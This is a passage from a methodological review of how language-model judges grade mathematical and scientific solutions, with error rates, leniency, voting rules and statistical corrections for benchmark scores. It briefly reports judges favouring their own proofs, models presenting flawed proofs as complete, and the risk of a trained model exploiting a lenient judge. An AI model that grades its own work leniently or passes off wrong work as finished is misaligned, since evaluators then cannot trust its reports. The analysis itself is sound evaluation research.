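Part of the scheme's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the experts marked with the same schemes. To measure this effect, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference and a new scheme that the experts had not used. Its over-marking was 0.48 with the reference alone, 0.22 with a new scheme from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.02 with one from o3. At least half of the drop in over-marking therefore doesn't depend on sharing the experts' scheme. The gain in accuracy depends on it more, since the average error fell from 1.33 with the reference alone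 to 1.16 and 1.20 with the new schemes, and to 0.96 with the experts' own.

### When the reference makes a judge more generous

Giving the six judges the reference solution as well as the marking scheme raised each one's average mark by 0.3 to 0.8. This helped o3, which had been too harsh with the scheme alone. The other five became less accurate, although the change was tiny for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rose from 1.14 to 1.34, and GPT-4o's rose from 1.83 to 2.20.

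Context-induced judge error would produce this pattern, since the judge gave more credit when it could see the reference solution next to the response. For five of the six judges, the marks didn't move closer to the experts', as they should have if the reference had only helped judges recognise valid progress that the scheme described too briefly. The experiment doesn't show whether judges credited responses with steps that appeared only in the reference, but it is some of the better evidence that a correct reference can add false credit.

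### Polished proofs with a fatal flaw

o3 wrote a proof for a 2022 Putnam problem that relied on an inequality that fails for some of the values it had to cover. When o3 graded the proof without context, it called it "essentially correct" and gave it a 7. With the reference solution and marking scheme, it found the flaw and gave it a 1. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without context differed most, and found that 80% were presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental logical error.

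Fluency bias could explain such cases, but the 80% means little without knowing how many of the other proofs were also polished. Most of them probably were. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in another collection of model-written proofs, only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong attempts included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and the rest were presented as proofs.

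A marking scheme can also mislead a judge. Ma and colleagues' best grader, which combines five runs of o3 with both documents, over-marked 10.8% of proofs by more than one mark and under-marked 12.2%. Some over-marked proofs had sections and lemmas that followed the scheme's structure, but their central claim was false. In others, the grader treated a false claim as a true one that lacked justification, and deducted too few marks.

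Some judges also marked their own proofs too high. With both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-marked its own proofs by 1.42 on average but under-marked o3's by 0.09. o3 showed no such bias toward its own proofs.

### How often judges and mathematicians agree on a verdict

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 competition problems, each marked correct or incorrect by one or two of 13 mathematicians. Roughly 10% of the proofs had two graders, who agreed 90.4% of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs.

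If two human markers make mistakes independently, agreement of 90.4% means each is wrong about 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-5 was wrong about 6% of the time. Both figures are too low if people and models tend to overlook the same errors. Agreement fell on harder material. On 560 solutions to Putnam problems, GPT-5 matched the human labels 83.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.9%.

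These judges graded the proofs without a reference solution. When Dekoninck and colleagues added the official solution, accuracy fell by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rose by 2.8 for o3. With 292 proofs, changes this small could be due to chance.

This result could still be consistent with ProofBench, where the reference made every judge less generous. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it would stay the same if the reference removed some false positives and added as many false negatives. The tasks also differ, because a judge that only marks proofs correct or incorrect doesn't have to assign partial credit, which is where context helped most in ProofBench.

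### Three cheap judges and two voting rules

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports the counts needed to calculate false-positive rates. Three inexpensive open-weight models judged 1,000 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, a set of expert-marked answers to 30 olympiad problems. Each judge received the problem, the reference proof, the response and general grading instructions, but not the problem's marking scheme, so this is L2L. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and by that standard the human experts passed 341 proofs and failed 659.

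Grayzel compared two ways of combining the three judges' verdicts. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave a precision of 0.855, while a majority vote gave a recall of 0.912. The table converts the published figures into error rates.

| Judge or rule | Failing proofs it passed | Passing proofs it failed | Total passed (experts: 341) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 (10%) | 64 (19%) | 340 |
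| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 (18%) | 38 (11%) | 423 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 (28%) | 16 (5%) | 508 |
| Majority vote | 107 (16%) | 30 (9%) | 418 |
| All three must pass | 45 (7%) | 76 (22%) | 310 |

The single judges' false-positive rates range from 10% to 28%, which includes the 17% estimated earlier for L2L on university coursework. DeepSeek passed almost exactly as many proofs as the experts did, although 127 of its verdicts were wrong.

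Requiring all three judges to pass a proof cut false positives sharply but also rejected more than a fifth of the good proofs. All three judges passed 45 of the 659 failing proofs. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have passed only about 3.

Many of those 45 proofs came close to passing. The experts had given 32 of them a 4 or a 5, and the other 13 a 3 or less. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a judge that considered one of the 32 mostly right had to choose between a 1 and a 6, and a 6 is a pass. When GPT-5.5 re-marked 25 of the 45 without seeing the earlier marks, it agreed with the experts on 15 and with the judges on 10.

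Grayzel repeated the experiment, again without the marking schemes, on ProofBench, where the experts' marks count as 94 passes and 341 failures. Requiring a unanimous vote passed 2% of the failing proofs, compared with 6% for a majority vote, but it also failed 41% of the proofs the experts had passed. A judge's false-positive rate on one collection is a poor guide to its rate on another. Gemma was the most lenient judge on IMO-GradingBench, but on ProofBench it passed 8% of the failing proofs, fewer than GPT-OSS's 11%.

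Paying for a stronger judge made little difference. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS agreed with the experts' verdicts 87.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. Grayzel contrasts this result with *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), in which cheap judges worked without a reference and were about 10% less accurate than the leading models. Providing a reference may close that gap.

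### Students' solutions and models' solutions

All the proofs so far came from language models. *RealMath-Eval* tests whether judges do as well on human work. It contains 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and 224 answers to the same problems that language models wrote in the manner of students. Experts marked both sets, as did four judges given a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The table shows how often a judge's mark was off by two or more points.

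| Judge | Model-written solutions | Students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The marking standard was fairly clear. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, 82% of the marks matched exactly and none differed by two or more.

Gemini 3 Pro made 64 large errors on students' work, often by grading too leniently. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious a mistake was, and the judge often gave credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation when the marking scheme allowed none. In another 20, it gave too much credit to work with logical gaps, such as a missing condition. Telling the judge to verify each answer before marking raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%.

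The researchers suggest that students' mistakes are more varied than models' mistakes and harder for a model to predict. They had a small language model estimate how likely each step was to follow from the one before, and its estimates were about three times as high for the models' faulty steps as for the students'. Differences in quality between the two sets could also contribute, since a fully correct solution is easier to mark exactly than a partly correct one.

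For a benchmark that scores language models, the relevant error rates are the lower ones on model-written solutions, which are still high for judges with a marking scheme. The comparison also shows that a judge's accuracy in grading one kind of author doesn't carry over to another, so a test on students' exam papers can't establish how well it grades models.

### Right answers that rest on unsound steps

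One way around these difficulties is to turn a proof problem into a question with a short answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does this for olympiad inequalities. In its benchmark, IneqMath, a model must find the largest or smallest constant that makes an inequality hold, or the correct sign between two expressions. A program or an S2S judge could grade either kind of answer.

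The answers were a poor guide to the reasoning. Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the 200 test problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions had both a right answer and steps that passed the benchmark's checks. For o3, the figures were 37.0% and 21.0%. If a correct solution needs sound steps as well as a right answer, 94% of Grok's solutions were wrong. A grader that checked only the answers would have accepted 70% of those wrong solutions, which is its false-positive rate. For o3, the rate would be 20%.

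A typical flaw is arguing from examples. In one illustration, the task is to find the minimum of an expression in a, b and c. The response gets 1 when all three are equal and 2 when a = 0 and b = c = 1, then gives 1 as the minimum. Two examples can't prove that, even if the value is right. On average, 60% of a model's solutions relied on special cases in this way, and 85% contained a logical gap.

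Language models produced these verdicts too, and Sheng and colleagues had to redesign the judge before they trusted it. They first asked a single model to assess the whole solution, both the answer and the steps. On 80 solutions that humans had labelled, it agreed poorly with the labels. They then split the task among five judges, each with one question:

- Is the final answer right?
- Does the solution draw a general conclusion from special cases?
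- Does it skip or assert a step that needs an argument?
- Does it calculate with rounded numbers where exact ones are needed?
- Is the arithmetic correct? (The judge turns each calculation into Python code.)

Their accuracy against the human labels was 100%, 91%, 96%, 96% and 71%, in that order. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93. Each accuracy figure covers only that judge's question, which is easier than grading the whole solution. A solution has to pass all five judges, so one false alarm fails it.

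The standard is also strict. The rounding judge fails any solution that adds or multiplies approximate values. That rule makes sense for proving an inequality, but it would fail much sound work in physics. This strictness probably explains some of the drop from 71.5% to 6.0%.

Human marking confirms the problem but suggests it is smaller. Dekoninck and colleagues had mathematicians check the derivations behind right answers to 2025 competition problems. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers had a correct proof. The two models gave similar numbers of right answers, so grading only the answers would have missed most of the difference between them.

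### Newer judges and research mathematics

Splitting up the task has also helped newer judges. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct, and a final call turns the reported errors into a verdict. In one proof of an IMO problem, an early lemma showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later step misused the lemma to claim that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. With the premise written out next to the argument, the judge caught the mistake.

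With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, the modular method and ordinary whole-proof judging both found about 90% of the wrong steps in 200 competition proofs, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the errors in a set of 100 research papers containing mistakes that their authors had later corrected. Neither method used a reference. As with the extraction call in S2S, the model could repair a mistake while rewriting the proof, so Barkallah and colleagues added an optional step that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

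*QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, describes a problem that mistakenly asked for a proof of a false statement. Some models produced a proof by falsely claiming that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, and nearly every leading judge gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1. On another flawed problem, judges marked down models that had correctly found a counterexample. Checking the problem statements would prevent both errors, but the first also shows that judges can accept a false claim about standard algebra course material when it leads to the expected conclusion.

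In graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found moderate to substantial agreement between an LLM judge and three human experts. On one topic, the experts attributed most failures to invented facts, while the judge attributed them to a wrong choice of algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the judge may miss subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, still relied on people to grade solutions in late 2026. Its first round had no formal grading, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The second and third rounds used human referees. For First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 experts spent a week in October reviewing solutions to ten problems from five systems, including GPT-6 Astra, without knowing which system had written each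 solution. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a referee could reward good writing without raising the mark for correctness.

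## How published STEM benchmarks use and check their judges

Few benchmark builders can get 30 experts to spend a week grading, so most use an LLM judge to grade every response and then check a sample of its verdicts themselves. Some of these samples contain very few wrong responses, so checking them couldn't have revealed many false positives.

### Comparing full solutions

*Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (Kumar, Peng et al., 2025) uses L2L in its simplest form. It tests six models on 71 graduate homework problems about probability and random systems such as queues and inventories. GPT-4o receives each problem, the correct solution and the model's response, and gives a mark from 0 to 100 for correctness and completeness. It marks each response three times, and the marks are averaged.

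They read some of GPT-4o's marks and comments and found them reasonable. They also marked three models' solutions to eight problems from past doctoral qualifying exams themselves, 24 solutions in total. GPT-4o's marks correlated with theirs at 0.77. The average gap was 3.8 points, and GPT-4o's marks were 0.6 points higher overall.

However, the humans gave all 24 solutions at least 74 points. The solutions came from the three models that had done best on the homework, so the check provides little evidence of how GPT-4o marks bad solutions. GPT-4o gave Llama 3.3 70B an average of 58 on the modelling problems in the homework, but the paper does not compare any of those marks with human marks.

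There are also slight signs of leniency in the published marks. GPT-4o's marks averaged 3.1 points above the human marks on the nine solutions that the humans marked below 90, and 0.9 points below them on the other 15. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because when a human mark happens to be low, GPT-4o's mark looks generous by comparison. But the two largest gaps were on the same problem, where the humans gave o1's solution 85 and o3-mini's 87, and GPT-4o gave them 95 and 98.

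Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, also show the judge both the full response and the full reference solution. For each of 50 statistics questions, the judge gives separate marks from 0 to 5 for correctness, explanation and reasoning. The overall mark weights these at 40%, 35% and 25%, so a response with a wrong result can earn 3 out of 5 even if the judge makes no mistake. This makes the overall mark unsuitable for a benchmark that counts solved problems, though it may suit a teacher.

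Nagarkar and colleagues used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. On correctness, the most accurate judge differed from the human markers by 0.76 points, and the least accurate, a version of DeepSeek-R1, by 1.06. The researchers conclude that the judges tended to give incorrect answers too many marks.

In one of their examples, a gambler with $50 bets $1 at a time on a fair coin and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 50/200, or 0.25. The response defined the random process wrongly, then calculated its long-run distribution, which is irrelevant to the question, and got 0.0519. The DeepSeek judge was given the correct solution but still scored the response 3.5 on each aspect, which its prompt defines as "mostly correct with only minor issues". It objected only to the starting distribution, and its own correction was also wrong. It gave a flawless solution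 to another problem 4.5, only one point more.

The partial-correctness illusion doesn't explain this well, because very little of the response was right. The response and the reference solution both model the game as a Markov chain, so a judge checking for overlap would have found some. The judge may also have been too small to follow the mathematics.

### Seeing both solutions but grading only the result

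*PhysElite* gives its judges a short reference answer, the full reference solution and the full response, and prompts them to find the final result in the response and grade only that. They accept any equivalent formula and any number within 5% of the reference. The Durham study's cork answer, about 2% above the official one, would pass here whether or not its physics was right.

The three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, are also on the leaderboard, so each one grades its own work. The researchers excluded the judge in the same family as the tested model only in a side experiment with calculation tools.

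The *PhysElite* judges' marks on 800 responses differed from human marks by 0.07 to 0.12 on average, depending on the type of answer. By subject, the gap ranged from 0.06 in mechanics to 0.13 in optics. But these marks are for the steps, which the judges grade under different instructions from the final answers. *PhysElite* reports no error rates for the final-answer verdicts, which produce the headline accuracy figures.

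In StudyBench, the judge also sees both full solutions, but its prompt states that a correct derivation with an incorrect final value is wrong. This should help against the partial-correctness illusion, though Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Their only check compares the judge with the rule-based program that grades each answer first. They assume the judge would accept everything the program accepts, and they treat the combined verdict as the truth, so by definition the judge cannot make a mistake. About 70% of the accepted attempts in this check depend on the judge alone, with no human labels to confirm them.

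Even a low false-positive rate could matter here. For most models, Chen and colleagues sample eight attempts and count a sub-problem as solved if any of them passes. If the judge independently accepted 5% of wrong attempts, a model that failed all eight times would still get credit 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). The real figure would probably be lower, because a judge that rejects a mistake once is likely to reject it again. For methods that use the grader's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, the researchers provide only the rule-based verdicts, so that the model can't learn to exploit the judge.

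### Grading without the reference solution

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that checks a solution step by step and declines to answer if it can't certify the result. A small model, gpt-oss-20b, scores the system's selected answer given the problem and the correct answer, much as in the second call of S2S. It is instructed to mark a wrong selected answer as wrong even if a correct argument appears elsewhere.

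They tested this grader on 200 cases constructed from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and it made no mistakes. The answer was the letter or text of the right option in 80 cases, the letter or text of a wrong option in 80, and empty in 40.

Cases like these are easier to grade than real ones because the question writer made the options distinct, so the grader only had to match a letter or a phrase. A real answer can state the right option in different words, or give the right formula with an extra factor of two. The system certified 105 real GPQA answers in its main configuration. A program could match 72 of these to an option, and the grader's verdict matched the program's on all 72. Gupta and colleagues did not check the other 33, which were free-form.

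The real answers also gave the grader few chances to make a false positive. The grader marked only 13 of the 105 wrong, so at most 13 of the 72 confirmed answers were wrong. Even if it made no errors on 13 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could still be about 20%.

On constructed cases from two mathematics sets, the grader made three errors, each time accepting an empty answer. Testing with empty answers resembles the earlier proposal to test for context-induced error by deleting a response's result. The grader may have mistaken the correct answer in the prompt for the candidate's. However, it accepted only 3 of 100 empty answers across the three sets, and a simple output error could also explain those three.

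Zahradník and Šuppa (2025), in *Trojsten Benchmark*, initially tried L2L on Slovak school-competition problems in mathematics, physics and programming. They found GPT-4's marks unreliable and inconsistent, so they had GPT-4 write a 10-point marking scheme from each reference solution. In a separate call, GPT-4 marked the response using only the scheme, without the problem or the reference solution.

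Competition organisers marked about 120 responses with the same schemes. GPT-4's marks differed from theirs by an average of 1.05 points in either direction and were 0.9 points higher on average, so over-marking accounts for about 0.98 of the 1.05 points and under-marking for the other 0.07. The marks run from 0 to 10, although the paper's abstract gives a 5-point scale. On 50 students' solutions with marks from the real competitions, GPT-4's marks differed by an average of 2.2 points and were 1.1 points higher on average.

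The organisers judged 6.5% of the marking schemes so broad that an incomplete or incorrect solution could score highly. One printed scheme, for a proof that a number of T-shirts is a multiple of 31, gives one point for each of ten steps. Two of the points are for defining variables, and a response that fails only at the conclusion gets 9 out of 10. The scheme that Ma and colleagues printed for their olympiad problem limits such high scores by capping the total when an essential step fails.

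Zahradník and Šuppa also had GPT-4 mark 112 of the reference solutions, and it gave them an average of 9.6 out of 10. This test can show that a judge is too harsh but not that it is too lenient, because a judge that gave every solution full marks would get a perfect result.

| Study | What the judge receives | What it returns | Check against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar, Peng and colleagues | Problem, reference solution, response | Mark from 0 to 100, averaged over three runs | 24 solutions, all with human marks of 74 or more |
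| Nagarkar and colleagues | Problem, reference solution, response | Three marks from 0 to 5 | Five models' answers to 50 questions |
| *PhysElite* | Reference answer, reference solution, response | Correct, partially correct or incorrect, averaged over three judges | 800 responses, but for step marks |
| Chen and colleagues | Problem, reference answer and solution, response, extracted answer | True or false | None |
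| Gupta and colleagues | Problem, correct answer, selected answer | Match or no match | None; 473 constructed cases, and 72 real answers checked by a program |
| Zahradník and Šuppa | Marking scheme, response | Mark from 0 to 10 | About 120 model responses and 50 student solutions |

None of these studies reports what share of wrong responses its judge accepted, apart from the constructed cases.

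### Averaging repeated scores

Suppose a judge's mark is the deserved mark plus a constant bias b and a random error that varies from run to run with standard deviation s. If the builder averages k runs, the expected squared error is

b² + s²/k.

More runs shrink only the second term. With b = 0.9, as in the Trojsten check, and an assumed s of 0.5, the typical error is 1.03 points for one run and 0.95 for three. No number of runs would bring it below 0.9.

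Kumar, Peng and colleagues cite the closeness of their three scores as evidence that the judge is reliable. Close scores suggest that s is small, but they provide no information about b, because even a judge that gave every response 100 would be perfectly consistent.

Majority voting on right-or-wrong verdicts makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, so it can make leniency worse. If a judge accepts a particular wrong response with probability p, a majority of three independent runs accepts it with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is about 10% for p = 0.2 and about 90% for p = 0.8.

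L2L's false positives seem to be mostly persistent, meaning that the judge accepts many of the same wrong responses on repeated runs. If each wrong response in Gao and colleagues' comparison had an independent 17% chance of passing on each run, the number of false positives would have had a standard deviation of about 4, but the reported standard deviation was about 1. This evidence is limited because there were probably only four runs.

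Averaging different judges, as *PhysElite* does, can cancel out only the biases they don't share. In Grayzel's experiment, three different judges accepted many of the same failing proofs.

### How agreement and correlation can hide false positives

Two studies from outside the natural sciences publish enough counts to calculate both error rates. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked a judge on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) checked one on 292 attempts to merge conflicting edits to a program. The table shows their results alongside the earlier estimate for L2L.

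| Judge | Overall agreement | Wrong responses accepted | Right responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2L on university coursework | 90% | 17% | 6% |
| Legal questions | 88% | 3% | 15% |
| Java merge conflicts | 78% | 0% | 35% |

The judge that agreed least with the experts accepted no wrong responses, and the judge that agreed most accepted more wrong responses than any other. Agreement also depends on the share of responses that are right. If 90 of 100 responses are right, a judge that accepts all 100 agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

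In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of grading criteria and with another on 87.0%, and most of its errors were false positives. The paper calls this bias preferable for a benchmark that ranks models. That is doubtful because weaker models give more wrong responses for a lenient judge to accept, which tends to narrow the gaps between models.

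Correlation does not measure constant leniency, because adding two points to every mark leaves it unchanged. The R² of 0.59 reported in the Trojsten check corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, the same as in the stochastic-modelling study. But on a 100-point scale, GPT-4 over-marked by 9 points in the Trojsten check, while GPT-4o over-marked by only 0.6 points in the stochastic-modelling study.

A small average difference between a judge's marks and human marks can also mislead. The DeepSeek judge in the statistics study had the largest errors of the three judges and the weakest rank correlation with the human marks. Yet its correctness marks showed no systematic difference from the human ones in a statistical test (p = 0.49), probably because marks that were too high offset marks that were too low.

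### What to look for in a methods section

The most useful figures a paper can report are the number of wrong responses in the human check and the number of those that the judge accepted. The first figure matters even when the judge accepted none because, as a rule of thumb, no errors in n cases is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3/n. The Java check's figures imply about 111 wrong responses, so the judge's false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

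The checked responses should also resemble those that produced the published score. They should come from both weak and strong models, and the judge should use the same prompt and return the same kind of verdict. Results can change a lot with a new sample or a modified judge. In the Java study, on 20 cases from a separate blind sample, another version of the judge accepted two of the four bad merges.

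Human labels need checking as well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label 135 examples. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge's κ with the experts' combined label was 0.82, and κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The Trojsten organisers' κ with each other was only 0.35 when they marked without the schemes, so some of the judge's apparent error there may be disagreement among the humans. A paper should also state whether its experts marked the result or the derivation.

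Benchmarks should publish the judge's full prompt, because small differences in wording can change what counts as correct. Readers should check how the prompt treats a sound derivation with a wrong result, how much numerical error it allows, and whether it lets a response offer several answers. They should also check whether any model graded its own responses.

If a benchmark publishes its responses and verdicts but no such check, a reader with the right expertise can quickly check the judge by marking a random 50 of the accepted responses. Only accepted responses can be false positives, so this takes less work than sampling from all the responses. With a judge like the L2L judge in Gao and colleagues' comparison, about five of the 50 would be wrong.

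## How judge error changes a benchmark score, and how to correct it

How much a judge changes a benchmark score depends on the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of wrong ones it accepts. A benchmark builder who knows both rates can use a short formula to predict the error in the score, then invert the formula to remove it. The correction can make the score less accurate if the rates come from a different model or from too few wrong responses.

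### From error rates to a score

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, TPR the judge's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate. A response can pass because it is right and the judge accepts it, or because it is wrong and the judge accepts it anyway. The expected score p is therefore

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR.

The comparison by Gao and colleagues implies that L2L accepts about 16.7% of wrong responses and rejects about 6.0% of right ones, which gives

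p = 0.167 + 0.772θ.

| True accuracy | Expected L2L score | Error in points | Share of passed responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.5% | +14.5 | 62% |
| 30% | 39.9% | +9.9 | 29% |
| 60% | 63.1% | +3.1 | 11% |
| 80% | 78.5% | −1.5 | 4% |
| 95% | 90.1% | −4.9 | 1% |

Weak models gain the most, and a model that never solved anything would still score about 17%. A very strong model loses points because nearly all its responses are correct, so most of the judge's errors are rejections of correct responses. The two errors cancel when the model's true accuracy is θ = FPR/(FPR + FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate. For L2L, this is about 73.5%.

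The slope, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J. Here it is 0.772, so the measured gap between any two models is about 23% smaller than the true gap. A benchmark therefore needs roughly 1.7 times as many problems (1/0.772²) to separate two models of middling accuracy as well as it would with a perfect judge.

On the 305 text-only problems, Gemma 3 27B solved 9.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 64.9% under S2S. If those scores were exact and the L2L rates held for both models, their L2L scores would be 24% and 67%. The ranking would stay the same, but Gemma's score would be about two and a half times its true value.

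### An earlier measure of leniency

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes the same behaviour with two different probabilities. In its experiments, language models graded short answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. In the paper's statistical model, a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P꜀. Otherwise, it marks the answer "correct" with probability P₊, which the paper calls the judge's leniency bias.

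| Judge | P꜀ | P₊ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Thakur and colleagues model a judge that grades correctly with probability P꜀ and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability P₊. They took values of P₊ well above 0.5 as a sign that judges tend to say "correct" when in doubt. Under this model, FPR = (1 − P꜀)P₊ and FNR = (1 − P꜀)(1 − P₊), so P꜀ is Youden's J, and P₊ is the true accuracy at which false positives and false negatives cancel in the score. A judge with P₊ = 0.69 therefore inflates the score of any model whose true accuracy is below 69% and deflates the score of any model above it.

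L2L's P₊ is about 0.73, close to GPT-4 Turbo's on trivia. The trivia judges were models from 2024 or earlier and graded short answers, so we can infer little from this match about why L2L errs.

### Error rates that differ between models

The projections assume that the judge has the same error rates on every model's responses, which probably isn't true. The 17% comes from Gemini 3 Flash. A weaker model may give answers so far off that any judge would reject them, so the projected 24% for a model that is 10% accurate may be too high.

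Such differences can also change a ranking. Suppose model A is 60% accurate and the judge accepts 17% of its wrong responses. Model B is 58% accurate, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge accepts 25% of them. B would score 65% and A 63%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured such differences on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right option. It had no answer key, which partly explains why its error rates are much higher than L2L's. The table shows the shares of responses that Mistral Large accepted as the judge.

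| Subject | Wrong, Gemma | Wrong, Qwen | Right, Gemma | Right, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.1% | 43.1% | 88.7% | 94.7% |
| Biology | 65.2% | 60.5% | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Law | 72.1% | 65.8% | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| Engineering | 36.3% | 20.4% | 70.5% | 65.0% |

Chance could explain the differences for wrong responses in the first three subjects, but probably not the one in engineering. The largest difference is in biology, where the judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's right responses and almost none of Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind.

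### Working back from a score

Solving the score formula for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. If L2L passes 40% of a new model's responses, the corrected accuracy is (0.400 − 0.167)/0.772, or about 30%.

A score below 16.7% would give a negative accuracy, and one above 94% would give more than 100%. Sampling error can cause this near the ends of the scale. A result far outside 0–100% means the assumed rates don't fit the model.

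Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the score and the two rates. Its core is the approximate variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of responses the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right responses that experts labelled.

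For the earlier score of 40%, with 305 graded responses and the judge's rates estimated from about 122 wrong and 183 right responses, the corrected accuracy is 30% with a margin of about 9 points. An interval based on the raw score alone would run from about 34% to 46% and exclude 30%. Grading more problems would narrow the margin, but even with an unlimited number, uncertainty in the judge's rates would leave a margin of 6 points, nearly all of it from the false-positive rate.

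Correcting one model's score with judge error rates measured on another can badly bias the comparison between them. When Fiedler corrected both biology scores with rates measured on Qwen, Gemma's 12.7-point deficit grew to 33 points. With shared rates, the correction divides the raw gap by J, which was 0.38 for Qwen, so it magnified a gap that already had the wrong sign. Using each model's own rates removed this bias, but the judge could barely tell Gemma's right responses from its wrong ones, and the interval for the corrected gap ran from −64 to +53 points.

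### How many wrong responses experts must label

If the true false-positive rate is 17%, the 95% margin of error for an estimate from m₀ wrong responses is roughly 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83/m₀). Experts don't know which responses are wrong until they have marked them, so they have to mark a random sample much larger than m₀.

| Margin on the false-positive rate | Wrong responses needed | Random sample, model 60% accurate | Random sample, model 90% accurate |
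|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 55 | 140 | 550 |
| ±5 points | 220 | 550 | 2,200 |
| ±3 points | 600 | 1,500 | 6,000 |

A hundred random responses from the 90% model would contain about ten wrong ones. If the judge accepted two of those ten, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

This has little effect on that model's own score. An error of 5 points in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected score by 5 × (1 − θ)/0.772 points, which is 0.6 for a model that is 90% accurate and nearly 6 for one that is 10% accurate. The error therefore becomes a problem when a builder checks the judge only on the best model and then uses it to score the whole leaderboard.

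Experts can find wrong responses faster by starting with those the judge rejected. With L2L's rates and a 90% accurate model, about 60% of rejected responses would be wrong, compared with 10% of all responses. To find false positives, which are wrong responses the judge accepted, experts would also have to sample the accepted responses, only about 2% of which would be wrong. They would then have to weight the two groups by size.

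Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a small pilot, for example ten right and ten wrong responses, to decide how to divide the remaining expert labels between the two groups. Their rule sets the ratio of wrong to right responses, m₀/m₁, at about (1/p − 1) × √(FPR/FNR). With L2L's rates, this gives five wrong responses for every right one when the score p is 24%, equal numbers when it is 63%, and more than five right ones for every wrong one when it is 90%.

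They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That figure is unusually favourable because the judge accepts 30% of wrong responses and the raw score is also 30%, so the corrected accuracy is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. With a raw score of 50%, the same judge and 200 labels give an interval about 21 points wide.

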